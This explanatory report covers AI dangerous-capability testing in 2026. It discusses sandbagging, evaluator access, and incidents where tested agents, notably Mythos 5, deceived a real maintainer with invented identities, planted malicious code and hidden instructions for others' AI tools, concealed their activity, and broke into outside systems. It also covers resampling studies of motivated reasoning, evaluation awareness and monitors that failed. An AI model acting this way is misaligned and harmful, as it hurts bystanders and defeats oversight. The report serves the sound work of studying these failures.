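Training on correct worked examples quickly recovered the hidden abilities in both cases. Jang and colleagues also found that adding a little random noise to the coding model's internal numbers temporarily raised its score in the test setting but only lowered it elsewhere. An AI monitor that saw only the answers could also distinguish the model from weaker, honest ones. Taylor and colleagues had found that their sandbaggers could escape this kind of monitoring after being trained to imitate a weaker model.

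These results justify some confidence in training on worked examples, but mostly for abilities that people already have, because somebody must supply a correct solution to the dangerous task. That may be impossible if the concern is that the model can do something no expert can. In both studies, the researchers also created the sandbagging themselves, and Taylor and colleagues warn that such models may be easier to restore than one that had its own reasons to underperform. A failure after several kinds of training is much better evidence of inability than a failure after prompting alone, but it isn't proof.

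### Who can run the tests

Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model in these ways. For a closed model, outsiders need the developer's permission, which companies often give voluntarily and on their own terms. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three degrees of access. With black-box access, evaluators can send requests and read the answers, and a developer may let them use a version that does not refuse requests. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal activity. White-box access is complete and lets evaluators train the model.

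An evaluator who can test only the public version after release cannot separate a model's abilities from the effects of its safeguards. Black-box access to a version without safeguards fixes this and is enough to demonstrate a capability when the model succeeds, but it is much less useful when the model fails. In the contest that Taylor and colleagues describe, evaluators using prompts and transcripts missed a model that was deliberately underperforming, which training revealed. Evaluators without white-box access usually cannot do that training. Anyone reporting that outside experts found no dangerous capability should therefore state whether those experts could train the model.

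Evaluators often have little time, too. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some evaluations last more than 20 working days. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November. At the median length of 15.4 hours, only about six runs would fit one after another into four full days, so AISI had to run several at once to complete twelve. Running more copies would not help if a model needed a week for a single attempt, and that model would fail a four-day test however capable it was.

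Developers have reasons to limit access, since an evaluator could leak trade secrets or details of how the safeguards work, and a dishonest one could use the unguarded model for a real attack. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with contracts, temporary accounts, records of everything evaluators do, and systems that let outsiders run some deeper tests without receiving a copy of the model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to give evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues suggest white-box access might be suitable when a model represents a sudden leap in capability, when its release depends on the results, or when technical tools can protect the developer's secrets during the tests. Models that their own developer rates as "Critical" seem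 obvious candidates for white-box access.

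## Harm and cost caused by the tests themselves

An organisation that receives an unguarded model can learn far more about it than one with only the public version, but it has to keep the model from affecting anyone outside the test. In the first half of 2026 and the following summer, several testers failed to do this, and their models pressured strangers, broke into companies' systems and deleted data during exercises meant to measure how dangerous the models were.

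### AISI's July 2026 incident

AISI was running seven models on two cyber ranges, its simulated networks for hacking exercises, to compare an existing range with a new one. Each agent had to work through a range and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Both settings were common in tests of the most capable models.

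According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but did not cover what the agents could do on the internet. From 25 to 28 July, some agents acted against real people and organisations, and AISI later counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs.

| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
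|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, but it researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also tried to persuade real people to run harmful files and planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools.

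Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for other agents working on the same challenge, which later agents found and used. OpenAI reports that its own model reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. GPT-5.6 Sol might have taken fewer unsanctioned actions if AISI had tested it alone. The open connection therefore made the results harder to interpret, as well as putting the public at risk.

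### What limited the damage

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The researchers soon found the malicious code, and AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* adds that AISI disabled access to the models for all users later that day and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre.

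By then the unsanctioned activity had gone on for up to three days. Ending the runs in one minute instead of sixty would have made little difference, but an alert on the first day would have prevented much of the activity. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this evaluation as it ran. Its general security monitoring raised the alert because the agent had used Tor. An agent that attracted less attention might have continued for much longer.

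AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and gives much of the credit to people outside the institute. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox that separated them from AISI's other systems, although they already had the internet access they were using. AISI concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance, and that there was no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

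AISI also found faults in its own preparation. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. This error does not fully explain the agents' behaviour, because they also went beyond their task in runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable with earlier models, and acknowledges that it did not reconsider this quickly enough as models improved.

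### The pause and the reforms

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, just over nine weeks after the alert, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most evaluation work could resume. AISI had first tightened control of internet access, which researchers now have to justify case by case, and introduced monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a run.

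The third change AISI made was to the design of its tests. Its researchers now assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, so they limit in advance how far it could get and check that the task has a permitted solution. AISI also began looking for earlier cases, and had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts containing nearly four million messages by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

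A simpler remedy is to tell the agent to stay off the internet. In AISI's later simulation, this instruction cut GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks from 12% of runs to 0.4%, which suggests that testers should always include it. But at that rate, 10,000 runs would still produce about 40 attacks. Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns testers not to rely only on instructions or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends giving agents few permissions, using credentials that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown.

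### Internet access that nobody meant to allow

AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet, but in the four incidents that Anthropic found in its transcripts, the connection was a mistake. Anthropic had meant to turn off only the cyber safeguards, as is usual in hacking tests, and the instructions described a simulation without internet access.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
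- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, assuming that it belonged to the exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into unrelated accounts, but stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task.

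These incidents did more known damage than AISI's, although the testers meant to run the exercises in isolation. Anthropic believes none of them would have happened if the isolation had worked. It also found that the cyber classifiers on its released model Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it has studied in depth. So the safeguards that Anthropic had switched off for measurement could have protected outsiders when the isolation failed.

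The chance that an attempted attack reaches the outside world is

P(isolation fails) × P(every other barrier fails, given that isolation has failed).

To use invented figures, if isolation fails in one run in 100 and classifiers miss one attack in 20, then one attempted attack in 2,000 gets out with both in place. With the classifiers off and nothing replacing them, one in 100 does. A separate monitor can make up for the missing classifiers only if it does not depend on the same mistaken belief. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

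OpenAI had a similar incident. On 29 July, Irregular, the security company that later tested GPT-6 Astra, told OpenAI that a model had broken into a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes a few such cases to internet access that the company had provided unintentionally. OpenAI notes that the same testing environment had produced related incidents with other developers' models. A single configuration error by an evaluator can therefore affect all the developers that use it.

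Meta also disclosed that a testing error had connected one of its models to the internet, where the model exploited a flaw at another company. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to treating all these cases as one kind of failure. Some testers connected their models to the internet by accident and AISI did so on purpose, while OpenAI's agents escaped containment on their own before breaching the AI platform Hugging Face. Martin thinks the cases shared a lack of monitoring. This seems the most useful diagnosis, because monitoring would have helped whatever the reason for the connection.

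### Containment against realism

Cutting off the internet makes a test safer but removes part of what AISI wanted to measure. A real attacker can look up a newly published flaw, fetch an unusual tool or read about a company's staff. An agent that fails in a sealed network might have succeeded with these resources, so isolation makes its failure even weaker evidence that it lacks the capability.

Developers have since given up much of this realism. In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. OpenAI has removed live internet access from the training of its most advanced models, as it explained that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It also has its strongest models continually test the containment, and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. AISI has kept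 internet access as an option but controls what an agent can reach.

These controls can preserve some of the realism. An agent that needs tools has to download files, but it does not need to post messages or open accounts, so a laboratory can put copies of common tools on a server inside the test and block everything else. The laboratory still has to monitor that server. OpenAI's researchers found that the agents involved in the Hugging Face breach had used OpenAI's internal software store as a message board, exchanging credentials and assignments over several weeks. When OpenAI rebuilt the system and deleted the board, the agents created another one by a different method.

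For its study of GPT-6 Astra in September, AISI replaced the outside world with a simulation produced by another AI model. Besides being safer, this let AISI do about 500 runs in each condition and keep them separate, which made its estimate much more precise. Attacks in 60 of 499 runs give a 95% range of about 9% to 15% for the true rate. Unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs give a range of about 11% to 35%, which would be wider if it allowed for the contact between agents.

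The simulation doesn't show how real people would react. In July a real maintainer became suspicious and refused the code, which is a little evidence about how well open-source projects resist such an attack. A simulated maintainer's reactions are only a model's predictions, so AISI's September study measures how often the agent attacks but is a poor guide to how often it would succeed.

An artificial environment may also change how the agent behaves. In an experiment that AISI published in April 2026, an agent in a sandbox identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research timeline, despite attempts to prevent this. It also worked out that it was being evaluated. AISI warns that an agent that knows this may not act as it would in ordinary use, and might deliberately underperform.

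Live internet access does not guarantee that an agent will treat its environment as real. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had access to the real internet and repeatedly described it as a simulation. AISI cannot be sure when its agent understood that its actions were real. In these cases, outsiders bore all the danger of a live test, while the researchers may have gained only part of the realism that was supposed to justify it. Live access is therefore easier to justify when an agent needs current information or unusual tools than when researchers want to know how it behaves if it believes the consequences are real.

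### Dangerous models and dangerous findings

Some tests require researchers to make a model more dangerous than the one they are studying. Wallace and colleagues, for example, retrained gpt-oss to find out how dangerous it could become. A thief who obtained one of these private retrained copies would not need the skill or computing budget to retrain the model. This risk depends on who can access the model's files and how long the laboratory keeps them, so network controls around an agent do not address it.

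The danger also increases when a developer gives outside testers a model without safeguards. Anthropic now requires partners to meet set conditions before running its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Stricter conditions make theft and accidents less likely, but they may leave fewer independent organisations able to check a developer's results.

A test can also produce dangerous knowledge. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique for getting round the defences of the best-protected AI systems. In October it reported that filtering the training data of open biological models was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it. Developers need such findings to repair or replace weak safeguards, but attackers can learn from them where to look for weaknesses. The risk is greater with open-weight models, because developers cannot recall them.

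Tests can do more harm in cryptography, where a model may find a weakness in an encryption method that people really use. The result that proves the model's ability also gives attackers a starting point. By contrast, a route into a simulated company is useless to a thief because the company does not exist. Sealing the network does not remove the danger, because the researchers still know the weakness and have to decide whom to tell.

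This became a public dispute in December 2026. According to a New York Times report summarised on Digg, the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The two companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced no pause, but said the companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to prevent their models from being used to develop new attacks.

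The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Whether a pause helps depends on how soon others could make the same discoveries. It gives defenders a lot of time if nobody else could find a weakness for a decade, but if rivals are months behind, it leaves defenders ignorant of a weakness that others will soon find. Restricting access to the findings makes sense either way, as long as the people who have to replace the vulnerable systems get access.

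Someone outside the companies also has to judge which findings are too dangerous to publish. Campus Technology's *Academic and Industry Researchers Join Forces to Advise on AI Security* (2026) reports that a group of mathematicians and computer scientists from universities and industry now advises on AI and encryption.

### Bystanders and delay

Unlike volunteers in a trial, the open-source maintainer in AISI's incident and the owners of the 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's package had not agreed to take part. They had no chance to prepare and received none of the information that the tests were meant to provide. Even a failed attack takes up the target's time, and someone has to investigate it afterwards. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the people they had contacted.

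The reforms at AISI and the large developers did not protect everyone. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events in October, after AISI had resumed testing. Agents in an alignment evaluation involving another organisation, Trajectory Labs, probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, but obtained no private data. Martin suggests that clearer civil liability and better monitoring might deal with the immediate failures in testing. Liability would at least move some of the cost from bystanders to the people who decide how to run the test.

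Incidents also delay other work. Anthropic halted outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and resumed them about a month later, according to The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026). Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic also briefly stopped some internal tests.

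On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it was pausing internal work on its upcoming model Astra until it had stricter security. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was also on hold. OpenAI paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

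A pause in testing is safest when development and release stop too, because otherwise models may reach users with less scrutiny. If open-weight models keep trailing closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, a nine-week pause in the highest-risk tests also uses up between a third and a half of the warning those tests could give.

Outside testers may also lose access to new models. In late September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Given the timing, the July incident may have been the reason, but the companies may have had others. Any break in testing was short for OpenAI, since AISI was testing a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra by 10 November.

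### Whether the tests revealed the behaviour or produced it

These incidents can be read as evidence that the tests worked. AISI had not previously seen an agent deceive a real person in this way without being told to, and it learned of the behaviour before more capable models were in wide use. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Scientific American that AISI's exercise was "good science and reasonable practice", but that it should have had dedicated monitoring from the start. He takes the behaviour seriously because it has appeared in models from several developers, all of whom have strong commercial reasons to prevent it.

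Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, places more emphasis on the test conditions. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says, arguing that describing this as an AI going rogue hides the human decisions that made it possible. The testers had set a hard task, switched off the filters and connected the agent to the internet, and in some runs they had mistakenly made it appear that no permitted solution existed. On this view, the incidents show what can happen when people give a capable agent a hostile goal and the means to pursue it.

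The conditions were clearly necessary for what happened, but not sufficient. AISI found no unsanctioned actions in the 44 runs completed by the five other models in its exercise. At Mythos 5's rate, about nine of those runs would have included such actions. Something about Mythos 5 therefore mattered too, although it may have been ability as much as willingness, since a weaker model might not have managed to keep up several false identities.

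Anthropic has moved towards the first reading. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept referring to the internet as simulated. After a longer investigation, which included experiments on the recorded sessions, it concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had been reckless about possible harm. Anthropic still considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where Claude isn't being asked to carry out a cyberattack.

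Some ordinary use may be close to the test conditions, although AISI stresses that the public cannot get the models in the configurations it tested. iTnews notes that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited customers for defensive security work without the safety classifiers it builds into Fable 5. Those customers also have reason to give the model difficult hacking tasks, so their use differs from the tests mainly in how much internet access they allow and how closely they watch the model.

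The claim that testing was needed to reveal the behaviour is only partly right. AISI designed its exercise to compare two ranges and discovered the deception through a security alert, so its security team deserves more credit than the test's design. By September AISI was detecting similar behaviour in a simulation, where no real maintainer was at risk. It might have done so earlier if anyone had thought to look, but before July the idea that an agent would invent people to get its code approved was largely theoretical.

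AISI's July records cannot show how much internet access and the disabled classifiers each contributed, because there were no matching runs without internet access or with the classifiers on. Finding out requires rerunning the model with one condition changed at a time.

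## Experiments that reconstruct an incident

Researchers who have the full record of an incident can restart the same model partway through it, change one piece of evidence, and see whether the model still attacks. In 2026, experiments of this kind led Anthropic to revise an explanation it had based on reading transcripts.

In July, Anthropic reported that Claude appeared to have attacked real organisations because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic based this on Claude's written reasoning, which regularly described the internet as simulated. In September, Anthropic acknowledged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it should not have been so definite about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". AISI had been more cautious in August about what the agent in its own incident believed, as Axios' *Safety testers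 find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported.

### What the transcripts left open

According to the July explanation, a false belief caused the attacks, so a model with the correct belief would have stopped. The transcripts show only that the statements about a simulation and the attacks occurred together. A strong drive to finish the task could be a confounder that pushed the model both to attack and to favor any reading of the evidence that made attacking acceptable.

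The two explanations call for different remedies. If a false belief caused the attack, testers could prevent such attacks by making it clearer which systems are real. If the drive to finish caused it, clearer signs might change what the model writes but not what it does.

### How a resampling experiment works

Resampling experiments can tell these explanations apart. One of Anthropic's experiments on Mythos 5 went as follows.

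1. The researchers chose a point in the recorded session, just before the model committed itself to uploading a malicious package to PyPI. This was action 67 of almost 1,900.
2. They edited what the model had in front of it. One version contained technical details, such as certificate information, suggesting that the systems were real. Another contained details suggesting that they were fake, and a third was unedited.
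3. They let the model continue from each version many times, because its output varies by chance. Another AI model made up the results of its commands, so nothing reached a real system.
4. An AI grader recorded whether the model took the action in question, and the researchers compared the rates.

In Pearl's notation, the experiment estimates

P(attack | do(evidence = real), history) − P(attack | do(evidence = fake), history),

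where the history is everything in the session up to the chosen point. Because the history is the same in every version, any difference in rates beyond chance is an effect of the edit. The history also comes from the incident itself, so the answer concerns that particular case.

### What changed the models' actions

Anthropic investigated three of its four incidents in depth, and each edit addressed a different causal question.

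| Model | Edit | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Details suggesting real systems | Do signs of reality deter it? | Acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs, with or without the edit |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the system was on the public internet | Does unambiguous evidence deter it? | No uploads by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | Do signs of reality deter it? | Acted against the company in 67% of runs, against 69% unedited |
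| Opus 4.7 | A banner saying that access was not permitted | Do signs that it lacks permission deter it? | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | Does an explicit ban deter it? | 0% |
| Internal research model | None | Was its decision to stop typical? | Stopped in 5.5% of runs |
| Internal research model | The real company's name replaced with an invented one | Did it stop because the company was real? | 0% |

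The details suggesting real systems raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. If this stated belief had driven its actions, the attacks should have become less common, but they did not. Belief still mattered to some extent, because the outright statement stopped the original plan completely. In 22% of runs, though, the model then looked for a simulated way to upload the package. Mythos 5 seems to have been willing to continue unless it was certain that the target was real, which would be reckless even if it sincerely believed the target was probably simulated.

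Besides removing doubt, the outright statement may have made the model suspect that someone was testing its conduct, because real servers do not normally include a statement that they are not part of an exercise. Anthropic acknowledges that its edits cannot perfectly reproduce the original conditions.

The timing of a warning also mattered. Without a reminder of which systems were in scope, Mythos 5 never stopped immediately. It stopped 90% of the time when a reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% when it had taken one turn since the reminder, and 40% when it had taken three. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Anthropic's later analysis of the AISI incident, where recognising harm early reduced attacks, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

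The July explanation did not fit Opus 4.7 well. When the researchers interrupted the session to ask, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. Evidence that the company was real therefore added no new information. The percentages are consistent with 48 runs in each condition. If that is the number, adding this evidence changed the outcome of one run, and adding the banner changed 22. With the banner in place, nearly all the remaining actions only read information. Opus 4.7 assumed it had permission and rarely questioned this, but it responded to signs that it was wrong.

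The internal research model's transcript is misleadingly reassuring because it shows the model recognising a real company and backing off. When Anthropic restarted the model from that moment, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. But if the decision depends on something fixed early in each run, most runs might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

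Anthropic also inserted sentences into the internal model's reasoning. A sentence stating that the situation was real made the model stop every time, and one stating that the situation was simulated made it continue every time. A neutral sentence raised the stopping rate to 14%, so inserting text has some effect regardless of its content. The fair baseline for the 100% stopping rate is therefore 14%, and the difference is still very large.

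Anthropic also tested this model with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. With that instruction, the model always quit within four turns of finding that its original target had gone offline. Testers could prevent some incidents by including such an instruction.

### The revised explanation

Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning about the evidence. The case for recklessness is stronger because it is based on what the models did when their information changed.

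Part of the case for bias comes from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from its session in isolation. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems, while in the session the model clearly read the evidence that way at only 1% of its actions. This comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the copies had not read the instruction that there was no internet access, which gave the original model a legitimate reason to expect a simulation.

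Another of Anthropic's experiments avoids this problem. Mythos 5 admitted possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read, even though who reads the answer has no bearing on whether a system is real. Anthropic also found signs of unspoken doubt in the model's internal activity, but considers them weak evidence because its tools for interpreting that activity can be wrong.

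### AISI's edits to the model's own summary

In October, AISI published a separate investigation of Mythos 5's attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project. When a session becomes too long for a model to process at once, the model writes a summary of its earlier work. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary from the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. They replaced misleading words, such as "persona", which referred to a real person. They then added up to 16 clarifications that the project's maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the exercise.

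The researchers ran each of ten models 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification. As in Anthropic's experiments, an AI model simulated the outside world. Once it had about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. If its chance of stopping in each run were above 11%, a set of 25 runs would include at least one stop more than 95% of the time. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to 3 in 25 runs.

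The position of the information may explain why this result differs from Anthropic's finding that one clear statement stopped Mythos 5. Anthropic placed its statement in the latest result, just before the model decided whether to upload the package. AISI's clarifications were spread through a long summary of an attack already under way, and Anthropic's experiment with reminders suggests that Mythos 5 is much harder to stop in those circumstances.

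Other models showed a similar gap between words and actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often went ahead with the attack in conditions where they said, if asked, that it would harm real people, and so did Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap remained clear in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers have such files too. It sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation. The researchers found no bad arguments that the maintainer was human, and they regard this one-sidedness as evidence of motivated reasoning. Some of it may be an artefact, because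 the maintainer really was human and bad arguments for that true conclusion would be easier to overlook.

As the attack went on, Mythos 5 said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, and this change over time is harder to explain away. An AI grader compared the change with what the model had learned in the meantime. The new evidence pointed against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and towards a link in only one.

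### Replications from the beginning

A resampled session contains the model's earlier misconduct, so resampling cannot measure how often a model would reach that point. Both organisations therefore built simulated hacking exercises and ran the models from the beginning. In Anthropic's version, the only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and the company counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. AISI used 100 scenarios and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

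| | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery of malicious code (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 32% |

Anthropic's rates come from 150 runs, while AISI ran each model 200 to 500 times. AISI's 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 is one run out of 300. Both studies find that Mythos 5 behaved worst, but their rates for Mythos 5.1 differ by a factor of about 100. AISI counted a narrower kind of act, and Anthropic's simulation included an AI auditor that tried to provoke misconduct. Neither figure is an estimate of how often these models would attack in ordinary use.

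The improvement since Mythos 5 also looks smaller when earlier models are included in the comparison. In Anthropic's exercise, Opus 4.6 took severely harmful actions in 21% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 22%, less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 was unusually bad, so returning to a more typical rate is not necessarily progress. But the older models may have done less harm because they were less able to.

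AISI's study shows why the reason for a low attack rate matters. GPT-5.5 never attempted to deliver malicious code, mostly because of practical obstacles. When Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did not attack, their reasoning usually described the attack as harmful or out of scope. A more capable successor to GPT-5.5 might overcome the obstacles, and AISI did find higher attack rates in GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

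Anthropic varied its replication of the attack on Hugging Face to test whether training that encourages reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating, was a possible cause. None of the company's eight production models carried out the simulated part of the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking did so in 38% of runs. This suggests that learning to cheat in training can make a model more willing to attack outsiders, although the simulated attack was much easier than the real one.

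### Evaluation awareness and the newer models

Anthropic and AISI interpret the newer models' better behaviour differently. Anthropic thinks better training is at least partly responsible, and one of its experiments supports this. It took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further with more exercises that teach appropriate limits, for example by rewarding the model for accepting that a task is impossible. The copy's average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5, which came from the same midpoint, scored about 4.1. Anthropic had left early versions of these exercises out of the released model's training, partly because it worried that they made the model lazy. It now considers leaving them out a mistake.

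AISI says the improvement might instead come from evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or belief that it is being tested. The tests concern alignment, which UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits set for it. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's runs, but newer Anthropic models did so much more often. A model that behaves well because it suspects it is in an alignment test might behave worse when it doesn't suspect one.

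Suppose that Mythos 5.1 would attack as often as Mythos 5 if it never suspected a test, and that suspicion always stops it. For awareness alone to reduce the attack rate from 60% to 0.3%, Mythos 5.1 would have to suspect a test in 99.5% of the runs in which it would otherwise have attacked. That is a very high share, but awareness may be concentrated in those runs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the earlier Mythos Preview considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, and more often in scenarios about loss of control.

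In Anthropic's training experiment, a change in training lowered the score for biased reasoning, but that score also comes from simulated tests, so the experiment does not settle the matter either. Exercises that teach a model to respect limits might also teach it to recognise when it is being tested. Both explanations could be true, and a resampling experiment could help separate them by removing the newer models' remarks about being tested and measuring whether the models then attack more often.

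### Whether attacks on a simulated target count

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. The target in a replication is simulated, so a model that says so is right, and it may attack only because it knows that nobody will be hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs on AISI's 100 scenarios that the results of its commands were fabricated, so AISI left it out of the main analysis of the Mythos 5 incident. In every run of Anthropic's hacking exercise with severe harm, the model seemed to regard the environment, or at least the people in it, as fake.

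Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment anyway, because models also make these statements when they are wrong. They cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often models showed awareness of being in a simulation in the company's internal use. One way to test their recommendation is to ask how much the statement reveals about where the model is. Suppose a model says that it is in a simulation in 89% of simulated sessions and 0.76% of real ones, and that one session in 1,000 is simulated. By Bayes's rule, the probability that a session is simulated, given that the model says so, is

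0.001 × 0.89 ÷ (0.001 × 0.89 + 0.999 × 0.0076) ≈ 10%.

Most such statements would then be false, as the recommendation assumes. But if half of all sessions were simulated, 99% of the statements would be true. These rates also come from different models and kinds of work, and hacking exercises seem to produce many more false statements. During its real incident, Mythos 5 described the results of 72% of its actions as part of a simulation.

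The incidents themselves are a stronger argument for AISI's recommendation. An evaluator who disregarded every attack in which the model claimed to be in a simulation would also have disregarded Mythos 5's attacks on real people and organisations, so the recommendation is clearly right for that model.

It is less clear what an attack in a replication implies about a model with no record of making this mistake. The chance of an attack on a real target is at least

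P(takes the real target for a fake) × P(attacks, given that it takes the target for a fake).

Opus 4.7's attack on a company it knew to be real shows why this is only a minimum. Replications can measure the second factor, but the first depends on how the model judges real systems. Anthropic's recorded sessions give some indication of this because they involved real systems. When researchers placed Mythos 5.1 in Mythos 5's session and asked, it acknowledged that the systems were real only about 65% of the time, the best result among the nine models tested.

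## Randomised trials of what people can do with AI

The experiments on Mythos 5 measured what a model does when it acts by itself. With biological weapons, the main worry is that a model could help a person do something they could not do alone. Researchers measure this with an uplift trial, in which some participants attempt a task with an AI system and the internet, and others with only the internet.

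### How an uplift trial works

Recruitment determines whom a trial's result applies to. A trial about beginners needs people with little laboratory experience, so researchers limit how much participants can have. Researchers cannot recruit the attackers they are worried about, and specialists told Paskov and colleagues that they rely on students and professionals, whose motives and incentives are different.

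A random draw decides who gets the AI, so that only chance separates the groups at the start. Before the trial, the researchers register what will count as success, so that they can't measure twenty things and report whichever came out best. Participants know whether they have an AI system, and what they expect from it may change how they work. The people who score the results don't need to know who had the AI, so the researchers hide this from them.

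Cheating by the control group is a bigger problem in these trials than in drug trials. A patient in a control group usually cannot get the drug, but anyone with a phone can open a chatbot, and search engines now display AI-written answers. Researchers can reduce the problem by giving participants computers that block AI services.

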